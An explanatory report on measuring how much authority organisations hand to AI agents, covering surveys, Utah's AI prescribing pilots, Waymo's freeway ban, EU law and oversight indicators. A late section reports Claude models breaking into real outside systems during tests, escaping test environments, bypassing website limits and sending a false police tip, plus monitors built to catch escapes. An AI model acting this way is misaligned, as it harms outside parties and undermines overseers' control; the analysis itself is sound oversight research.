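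The share is lower in security teams. Darktrace, which sells AI security software, reports that 14% of security professionals said AI could act independently in their operations centre, including by fixing some problems, while 70% said it could act only with human approval. The Cloud Security Alliance also gives the 14% figure, but it appears to come from the same survey.

Stricter definitions produce low figures too. Gartner (2025) found that 15% of 360 IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which it defined as agents that need no human oversight. In a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core business processes, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine operational tasks. Both surveys date from mid-2025. Gartner's question has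 little in common with the one behind October's 70%, so the two figures don't show that delegation grew almost fivefold in under a year and a half.

### Counting decisions instead of organisations

Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026* (2026) measures the share of decisions rather than of organisations. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. This figure and the finding that 70% of organisations let AI act alone can both be true. Suppose agents make 100 decisions at each of ten firms. Three firms check every decision, and the other seven each check only some, 390 of 700 in total. Then 70% of the firms let agents decide some things alone, and people verify 69% of all decisions.

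However, subtracting the 69% from 100% does not give the share of decisions delegated to AI, because a person can verify a decision after it has taken effect. The figure also depends on respondents knowing what proportion of decisions their colleagues check, which few companies are likely to record.

### How 41% and 6% fit together

EY contrasts the 41% of organisations whose agents make or approve material decisions with the 6% that have what it calls an "agentic chain of control". To qualify, an organisation needs all three of monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of its agents. Many of the other 94% still have some controls. In the survey, 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% had real-time oversight of most or all agents.

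Even if all of the 6% with full controls were among the organisations whose agents make material decisions, about 35% of organisations would still have given agents that authority without full controls. Many of them may lack a dependable way to reverse an agent's actions. How serious this is depends on which controls are missing and what respondents considered "material".

Organisations with full controls were more willing to delegate. 54% of them would let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. The group with full controls has only about 105 respondents, so the margin of error on the 54% is roughly 10 points, but the gap is too large to be chance alone. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect such a gap if organisations first built controls and then widened agents' authority. A single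 survey can't establish that order, and organisations that were keen on agents from the start may have bought more controls.

EY also found that 99% of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the previous year that required someone to step in or repair something. This figure is too broad to be useful because EY did not assess severity. A misfiled document could count the same as a wrongly paid invoice.

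### Who answers and who pays

Executives may not know what their agents are allowed to do. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives said AI had a high level of autonomy in security operations, compared with 14% of all respondents. In the survey Zorz reports, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

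*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar gap among 202 technology and security leaders. While 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% limited agents to the minimum access their work required. And 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents, so they can hardly say what share of those agents act alone.

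Survey answers can also be hard to interpret because "AI" covers many kinds of software. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The types include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which businesses used long before today's agents, so the answers could describe older software, such as a program that copies invoices between databases.

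Many survey sponsors sell products or services that the results make look necessary. Mascellino's article reports a survey that the research firm EMA conducted for Cequence Security, a security vendor, and EMA recommended automated detection and containment. EY (2026), which advises companies on AI governance, headlined its press release with the link between connected controls and greater savings. Zorz's article quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells software that limits which systems can reach one another.

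Companies that sell controls for AI agents benefit when a survey reports that agents have a lot of authority and little oversight. A low figure for authority can also help a sponsor, by suggesting that customers need help to delegate more. TCS sells AI services, and the Harvard Business Review survey was sponsored by Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Sponsors therefore don't all push the figures in the same direction. They probably influence the choice of questions and headlines more than the answers. Asking similar samples the same question under different sponsors would show how much sponsorship affects the results.

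### Did companies become more cautious in August?

VentureBeat's 56% was down from 75% in July. Both figures cover organisations with autonomous agents, which made up about 118 of August's 140 respondents. If July's group was the same size, the 95% margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 118 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 118) ≈ 0.12

The fall would then be 19 points, give or take 12. That range would include zero only if July's group were smaller than about 26, so sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

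This calculation assumes random samples, but VentureBeat's July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups. Plumb checks one difference between them. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. In both months they favoured unreviewed changes more than other respondents did, so having more of them should have raised August's figure. Among these decision-makers alone, the share favouring unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%.

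Other answers suggest that the groups differed in ways Plumb couldn't check. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies seldom adopt software that quickly. July may also have been unusual. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of organisations that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July, although agents that had passed evaluation failed customers just as often.

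*Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports that 66% of June respondents allowed unreviewed production deployment or were building towards it. If that figure covers only organisations with agents, the share fell 10 points by August, which could be chance. If it covers all respondents, the equivalent August figure is 47%, a fall of 19 points.

VentureBeat's data are therefore good evidence that August's respondents were more cautious than July's, but weak evidence that companies changed their minds. Surveying the same companies each month, and reporting current practice separately from plans, would show whether they did.

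### Inventories of agents and tools

In an inventory, researchers list the agents or tools that exist and record what each can do, which avoids the problem of asking executives. The AI Agent Index does this for prominent agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Its 2025 edition covered 30 agents and applied the five autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3, and browser agents at L4 or L5.

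The index also records what developers disclose about safety. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of 13 agents its researchers considered at the frontier of autonomy. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from internal safety testing. Some developers may have tested their agents without publishing the results, so the index measures transparency better than safety. It also counts each product once, however many people use it, and can't show which settings users choose.

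*How are AI agents used?*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers about 177,000 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. It sorts them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use over the period.

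This is one of the few long-running measurements that doesn't depend on a company's account of its own agents. But it shows what agents could do, not what they did without approval. An agent with an email tool may still have to ask before sending each message. The study estimates use from downloads, so a tool that someone installed and never ran counts as much as one that runs all day. It also misses tools that companies build for themselves, which probably include many that handle customers' money. Software development accounts for about 90% of the downloads, so the trend may not reflect other fields.

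### What official statistics ask

Government statistical offices have large, carefully drawn samples and no commercial interest in the results, but they mostly ask about AI adoption. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. These questions don't distinguish a firm that uses a chatbot to edit letters from one whose agent settles insurance claims.

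Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, comes closer to measuring authority. Its business survey lists several types of AI, including AI that automates workflows or assists in decision-making. But that category includes both AI that advises a person and AI that acts in the person's place.

One added question could separate them: "In the last two weeks, did an AI system at this business do any of the following without a person first approving that specific action?" Respondents would tick all that applied from a list of actions, such as paying money, agreeing a contract, deciding a customer's case or changing a live computer system. Naming the actions would avoid most of the confusion between the four surveys, and the two-week period would exclude uses that are only planned. The question should also offer "don't know", because many organisations have no reliable list of their agents.

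## What does a cautious handover of authority look like?

Surveys can show how many organisations let AI act alone, but not how carefully they handed over that authority. Careful handovers are easiest to study where an outside body decides how fast a machine gains authority. In October 2026, Utah let an AI begin prescribing acne treatments under an agreement that phases out physicians' prior approval. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days after three of them entered a construction closure, but let their city service continue.

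### Utah's acne pilot

The AI belongs to Nolla Health, whose app uses photographs of an adult's face and structured clinical data to choose among preapproved treatments. It can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and it doesn't treat severe acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review, which amount to this schedule:

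| Patients | Prior approval by a physician | Review afterwards | Delegation share, by prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100% | Not needed | 0% |
| 101 to 500 | 0% | Every decision | 100% |
| 501 onwards | 0% | A weekly sample | 100% |

Prior approval therefore drops from 100% to zero in a single step, and only the later review decreases gradually. A physician who finds a mistake the next day can contact the patient, who may already have used the cream. That delay is tolerable for a mild skin treatment but would be much less so for a drug that can do serious harm in one dose.

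Other accounts of the stages differ. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the second stage covers 500 patients and has daily reviews. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter rules. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only after the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no *hard stops* "across hundreds of cases". A hard stop is a rule that makes the AI refuse a patient or pass them to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant or under 18. After that stage, physicians review decisions weekly, and in the last stage they audit at least 10% each month.

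Under the state's version, the AI does not advance if it misses a benchmark. If advancement depended only on a patient count, the AI could advance however badly it had performed.

Utah's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the uses in the company's proposal. All parties must sign a written approval before the proposal can change, so Nolla can't widen the AI's authority with a software update.

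### What the benchmarks can show

If the AI agrees with physicians in 285 of 300 cases (95%), the 95% Wilson interval for its true agreement rate runs from about 92% to 97%. The hard-stop test is weaker because it depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only 20 of the 300 should have, and the AI caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 16%. Adding invented patients who should trigger hard stops would test this faster.

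Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, so a 95% threshold is slightly below the rate it reported. High agreement also doesn't show that the AI is accurate, since physicians who see its choice first may simply accept it. The state partly addresses this in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, where it expects companies to publish how often the AI and its reviewers disagree, compared with how often human reviewers disagree with each other. That baseline is useful only if the human reviewers haven't seen the AI's answer, because two physicians who both defer to the AI will also agree with each other.

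The final stage catches problems slowly. If the AI writes 300 prescriptions a month and one in 200 is wrong, a 10% audit has about a 14% chance of including a wrong one in a given month, and about an 84% chance over a year. The state also requires immediate review of any reported harm, but patients may not recognise a poor choice of acne cream as an error.

### How an earlier pilot changed

Utah's first prescribing pilot uses such a schedule. Its AI, made by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients before they are issued and to review those for the next 1,000 patients after. Physicians then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

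After about three months of operation, physicians still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the cases where its AI and clinicians disagreed as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team had found possible weaknesses in how the system handled deliberate misuse by users.

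The state later made the first step harder. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, even if nearly all were for blood-pressure drugs, and the AI could then renew even antidepressants without prior approval. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions. If the groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, the AI needs 2,250 supervised prescriptions before it can renew drugs in every group without prior approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list, one of them for irregular heartbeats.

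### Who decides and who is liable

In Utah, a pilot needs approval from both the state's AI office and the head of the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Companies can propose benchmarks, but the office and the agency have to approve them. The office has a stake in how fast authority is handed over, because its aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public.

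In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the AI office declined to suspend the pilot, partly because physicians were still overseeing it. The board has since formed a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

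Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's system needed approval as a medical device. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene in the renewal programme. Utah says its agreements leave federal authority intact.

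A patient harmed by a prescription can still sue. The company must carry insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money, and Nolla's terms of service cannot disclaim liability for medical harm. Every prescription is also issued under a human physician's licence, even in the later stages, when no physician reads it first. This gives patients someone to hold responsible, but a researcher who counted prescriptions by the name on them would miss the delegation, because every prescription names a human.

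### Driverless cars

A permit, unlike an SAE level, can limit where a driverless car may drive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and serving the public (deployment).

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV restricted the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and did not wait for someone to get hurt. Waymo says the Highway 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

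The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving six days after the closure incident, but more than six days after the first such incident. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo had already halted freeway rides in the state once in 2026, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

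The restriction applies only to freeways. Fortune reported on 18 November that Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo went further than the DMV required and suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: two in California, plus Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The Californian restriction has no end date and will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

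In October 2023 the DMV had taken broader action against Waymo's rival Cruise, suspending its deployment and driverless-testing permits 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so even this suspension moved it back to an earlier stage instead of ending its programme.

### When the law requires a person

European law sets requirements for human involvement that don't depend on a particular pilot. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand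 human intervention and contest the result. A lender could therefore comply with a delegation share of 100%, as long as a person steps in when a customer asks.

Courts have treated decisions as automated even when humans were nominally involved. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated scores but left lending decisions to banks. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided Article 22 of the GDPR by pointing to the bank's final say. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber over drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

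Both courts looked at whether people had affected the outcome, but neither set a numerical threshold. A bank could measure its staff's influence by reporting how often they approve applicants with failing scores. A rate near zero would suggest that the score determines the outcome, unless the staff can show that they had good reasons to agree with it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but when a system identifies people remotely, for example by face, two people must usually verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

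These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Five things to measure

The Utah and California cases suggest five measures that an observer could apply to other handovers:

| Measure | Utah's prescribing pilots | Waymo's freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
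| Length of each stage | Depends on cases and results; a pilot can last 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions | The restriction has no fixed end |
| Evidence needed to advance | For Nolla, at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Waymo must correct the problems to return |
| Who decides | The AI office and the licensing agency | The DMV |
| Speed of withdrawal | For Nolla, a report within 24 hours of a severe event, then an immediate return to full human review | Six days after the 5 November incident |
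| Scope of withdrawal | One drug, or the whole pilot | One type of road |

The Utah entries are mostly rules, and practice can be less cautious than the rules suggest. The state expects companies to publish the date of each advance and the results that justified it, which would show whether they follow the schedule. Observers should also record how many cases the system handled in each stage, because a busy service can gather more evidence in a week than a small one does in a year.

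These cases may differ most from ordinary software on the measure "who decides." Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, chose both the evidence for changing its default to auto mode and the date of the change.

### The cost of waiting

If a machine already does better than people, slowing the handover leads to avoidable deaths or wasted money. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, each passenger who switches to a human driver because of the ban is more likely to be in an injury crash.

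But the 82% is Waymo's own figure and an average across its driving. A car can be safer overall and still handle construction zones badly, putting road workers in danger. The DMV restricted only freeways, which kept most of the benefit on city streets.

Doctronic makes a similar argument about medicine. In its proposal, the company says all but five of Utah's counties have at least some areas that are short of primary-care doctors. It also cites estimates that patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed cost $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct health-care spending. Slow renewals cause only part of that, and the proposal gives no figure for their share. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, disputes that renewals are low-risk, since a patient's condition may have changed or a laboratory test may be overdue. The state could not settle the question early on because it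 had scheduled most measurements of benefit for the pilot's later phases. Measuring waiting times and missed doses from the start would show how much harm the delay does.

A simple calculation shows how much caution is worth. Suppose physicians handle 10,000 renewals a month and get 1% wrong. The AI probably gets 0.6% wrong, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw and gets 5% wrong. Handing over now would prevent 40 errors a month if the AI is sound and cause 400 extra if it isn't:

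0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 400 = −4

On average, waiting is slightly better. If a month of supervised cases cuts the chance of a hidden flaw to 5%, each further month of waiting would lead to 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 400 = 18 more errors on average. By this calculation, it is better to hand over authority as soon as the evidence arrives, which could take days for a system with many cases. It is also better to be able to withdraw authority quickly, because a flaw causes 400 extra errors a month until somebody notices it and takes the authority back.

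## Which trends would show delegation outrunning institutional caution?

Comparing trends in areas such as authority and oversight can help show whether people are handing over authority too fast, as can looking at what organisations do when something goes wrong. No single delegation share would show this, because the risk also depends on the task and how well the system has been tested. A firm can let software pay every approved invoice at little risk, while a hospital that lets an untested agent set 5% of its drug doses is being reckless.

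*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) describes one such comparison, the *oversight gap*, which is the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. The paper is about companies that use AI to develop AI, but the idea applies to any organisation with agents.

The gap can widen even if the delegation share stays the same. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 code changes a month, 20 of them seriously faulty, and reviewers catch 15. A year later, a better agent makes half as many mistakes per change but writes 3,000 changes a month, so 30 are faulty, and the same reviewers, now overloaded, catch 12. The faulty changes that get through rise from 5 to 18 a month, or from 0.5% to 0.6% of all changes. A person approves every change in both years, so the delegation share, measured by code changes, stays at zero.

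### Six indicators

The table lists six tests an auditor could apply to a firm or an industry. The thresholds are suggestions, and a regulator might reasonably choose others.

| Indicator | Delegation is outrunning caution if | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The delegation share rises for a year while reviewers catch a smaller share of planted errors, or auditors check a smaller share of the work | Human comments per line of code have more than halved in open-source AI projects, but automated reviewers beat people at spotting visibly dangerous commands |
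| Incidents | After most serious incidents, the agent has the same authority 90 days later, and nobody has published evidence that the cause is gone | Mixed: California and Anthropic withdrew some authority, while Anthropic's customers gave their agents more |
| Defaults | Most changes in a year that let agents do more without asking come before any independent test | Anthropic paid outsiders to test Claude Code's new default, but chose the tests and the date itself |
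| Irreversible work | Agents gain authority over payments, contracts or medical decisions as fast as over code | About a fifth of organisations in EY's survey let agents start payments or sign contracts, but a single survey can't show growth |
| Reliability | Agents act alone on a type of task where their failure rate could exceed the limit the firm has set | Reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy |
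| Way back | Staff can't restore a minimum service within a stated time after the firm switches its agents off | Mostly anecdotes from AI companies |

For the oversight test, a firm should report one catch rate for people alone and another for people and software together, because good software can raise the combined rate even while people catch fewer errors. The firm would have to plant about 385 errors in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%.

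Percentage points are a poor way to compare how fast delegation is growing for irreversible work and for other work. If the share of code changes that agents make without approval rises from 90% to 95%, and the share of payments rises from 5% to 10%, both rise by 5 points, even though code had much less room to grow. Comparing odds (the delegated share divided by the rest) avoids this problem. The odds rise from 9 to 19 for code and from 0.053 to 0.111 for payments. Both roughly double, so the test would count them as growing equally fast.

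The reliability test requires figures that firms seldom collect. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others suggest in a paper that developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy. Showing that an agent rarely fails takes a lot of evidence. By the formula used for Vercel's trial, an agent needs about 3,800 consecutive successes to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000.

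An AI agent's freedom can grow much faster than the evidence that it is reliable. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under Claude Code's previous default. Anthropic attributes this to sessions pausing less often, not to the agent being more reliable.

The last indicator is whether a firm's staff could still do the work without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises the concern that people lose the practice they need to step in when AI does the work, as Bainbridge argued about earlier automation. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues also quote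 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. A firm could test itself by switching off its agents in one department for a day and measuring how much of the work its staff can do.

A positive result on only one of the six indicators would be weak evidence. If each indicator had a 20% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors were independent, at least one would give a false alarm in 74% of years, but at least three would do so in only 10%.

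### What each side predicts

Neither Kapoor and Narayanan nor their critics have made predictions about most of these indicators. The table infers what their arguments imply.

| Indicator | Normal-technology prediction | Critics' prediction | Would embarrass the normal-technology view | Would embarrass its critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | People approve fewer steps, but audits and monitoring catch as many errors | Work piles up faster than anyone can check it | Catch rates fall for years and firms keep delegating | Catch rates rise along with delegation |
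| Incidents | Firms or regulators withdraw authority and restore it in steps | Firms fix the immediate fault and carry on | Serious incidents recur without any withdrawal | Firms give up profitable authority for long periods |
| Defaults | Customers and regulators insist on tests | Vendors loosen defaults to keep up with rivals | Cautious vendors lose their customers | Vendors wait for outside tests, even when rivals don't |
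| Irreversible work | It lags many years behind code | It catches up quickly | Payments and medical decisions reach the level of code within two or three years | Agents become cheap and capable, but the lag doesn't shrink |
| Reliability | Authority follows reliability, because errors cost money | Authority comes first | The least careful firms fail more often and still win | The least careful firms lose business |
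| Way back | Supervising AI becomes skilled work | Firms stop training people for work they expect to automate | Essential services can't run without agents | Firms pay to maintain skills they rarely use |

Kapoor and Narayanan write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they have joined several efforts to agree on indicators with their critics. They also plan to turn their agent benchmark, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. That would show when their thesis that AI is a normal technology faces its hardest test, but it would not measure how much authority anyone had given the agents.

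### Permission lists and oversight retrospectives

Many of these indicators require records that only the organisations can keep. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for AI companies, two of which directly concern authority.

An *AI permission list* records which actions AI systems may take and how much human approval or review, if any, each one needs. Chan and colleagues suggest that the list cover actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and reading sensitive data. For each action, the company would report the usual rule and any notable exceptions.

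Comparing a company's lists of what its agents may do over time would show whether their authority is widening or narrowing. In March, the list might allow agents to edit test code freely and change production code once a person approves, but forbid them to start a training run. If September's list lets an automated reviewer approve the production changes, the company has widened its agents' authority. Companies should find such lists fairly easy to produce, since they already have to decide what their agents can access.

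Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a list may differ from practice. A company might grant exceptions readily, or its staff might approve requests without reading them. A list also doesn't show how reliable the agents are, and a detailed one could help attackers. They suggest that a summary would be less sensitive, such as a statement that AI can't change production code by itself.

An *oversight effectiveness retrospective* would test whether the reviews work. A company takes a random sample of AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments or logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each item it records:

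- whether a person reviewed it, how, and with how much help from AI
- any defects and how severe they were
- whether the defects came to light during review, after review or after release

It matters most whether defects are found before or after release. Suppose a company samples 200 changes that people reviewed and finds 12 defects, 10 of which the reviewers caught before release. It also samples 200 changes that only software reviewed and finds 6 defects, 5 of which reached users. The human reviewers did better, even though their sample had more defects, because at most 2 defects reached users. The company may have sent people the more difficult changes, though, so it should compare changes of similar risk.

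Retrospectives are harder to produce than permission lists because people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and some defects surface only years later. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. A company with many undiscovered defects would then appear to have good oversight.

They suggest that companies begin with permission lists, records of how researchers spend their time, and surveys on AI's role in high-stakes decisions. A survey might ask whether people followed an AI's recommendation largely unchanged when deciding to launch a training run. Governments would set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. The measures they recommend for this reporting include the high-stakes surveys and incidents in which AI tried to subvert the company's research, but not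 permission lists or retrospectives, so governments would learn how AI influences major decisions but not what it is allowed to do on its own.

Companies would collect most of these data themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that some might understate their automation to avoid government intervention. Outside organisations could check the figures. Many of the measures also lag, so there may be little time left to act once they show a problem.

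Bodkin and colleagues criticise the proposal for not stating what level of any measure would be excessive. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their own automation, but neither has said what level would make it stop or slow down. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose include a threshold. If the people responsible for a piece of work can't explain it, they must stop developing it until they can. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its permission to release anything. No AI company has tried these audits, but one could attach the same kind of rule to a permission list, for example by withdrawing a permission when a retrospective finds too many defects.

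### What companies do after incidents

An organisation's response to an incident is a direct test of its caution, because it has to decide whether its agents should keep their authority. An observer can record how long the organisation took to notice the problem, how long it then took to restrict the agent, what the restriction covered, and what evidence it required before lifting the restriction.

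Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed several serious incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the tests ran the models without their normal cyber safeguards, and in one case an outside company's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

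Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automated check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the check finds one, it blocks the action before it is carried out, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent evaluations for similar cases and found that models had exploited other mistakes in the setup of test environments, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

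In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. The company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). These responses resemble institutional caution, since Anthropic withdrew authority where things had gone wrong and set conditions for the reassigned teams to go back.

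Detection was much slower. In one of the October cases, Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune. An agent that performs 1,000 actions a day would perform another 60,000 in two months. Fast withdrawal is therefore of limited use when detection is slow.

During the same months that Anthropic removed Claude's live web access in its own evaluations, it reduced the permission customers' agents needed to use the web. It made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August, while it was still disclosing the break-ins. In September it let actions approved by the automated reviewer skip the browser extension's separate check for each website. Less than two weeks after the October report, it announced auto mode as the default for most of its other apps.

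Anthropic has an argument for treating the two differently. It calls the models' behaviour in the break-ins misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on their assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and didn't hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its staff also accept the risk. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, reports that two members of the Claude Code team told him almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode.

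The argument is weaker for the October incidents, some of which happened in internal use rather than in tests. Some of Anthropic's evidence on the break-ins is also worrying. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The best evidence on whether customers' agents are safe would be a comparison of similar incidents per million actions in auto mode and in internal use.

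Other responses are mixed too. California restricted Waymo to city streets, and Amazon required extra reviews for its most important systems. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training, slowed some releases and given some models to selected partners first, but that "neither is stopping".

The indicator accepts published evidence of a fix as an alternative to withdrawing authority, because withdrawal isn't always the right response. If an incident came from a badly configured test environment, fixing the configuration may do more good than restricting every agent. Counting incidents can also penalise honest companies, since a company that searches its old records will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

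### The gradual-disempowerment argument

Kapoor and Narayanan see automated review as ordinary engineering and think approvals can disappear without people losing control. They suggest audits, monitoring, fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, and designs that make actions reversible.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if each of these systems works. They expect competition to remove human influence through steps that each look reasonable. Suppose, for example, that every bank has an officer check the small-business loans its agent recommends. One bank lets the agent approve loans under $10,000 alone, and its customers get an answer in a minute instead of two days. Other banks follow to keep their customers, and later they all raise the limit to $50,000. They expect to need fewer loan officers, so they stop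 training new ones. Nobody decided to remove people from lending, but eventually few people could check the agents' work even if a bank wanted them to.

Three other parts of the argument make the process hard to reverse:

- A firm can copy an AI system as often as it can pay for the computing power, while a person takes years to train.
- Regulation of human labour is extensive, but AI systems face few equivalent rules or costs.
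- Firms that profit from AI can use the money to influence law and culture, which weakens the institutions that might otherwise restrain them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need human work. If that need disappears, so does much of the pressure to serve people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Better automated reviewers would not solve this problem, because they only check whether an agent follows instructions.

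Competition seems to reward delegation. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode is the cause, a firm that keeps manual approval produces about a fifth fewer pull requests than rivals that use auto mode. But people who switched on auto mode early may already have been more productive, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of their value.

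Kapoor and Narayanan accept that competition can reduce safety and say this has been extremely common, citing American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and garment factories. In their account, it happened because companies could pass the cost of accidents on to others, and ended when regulation made them pay. Kulveit and colleagues also want rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether regulation can survive pressure from the companies it restrains.

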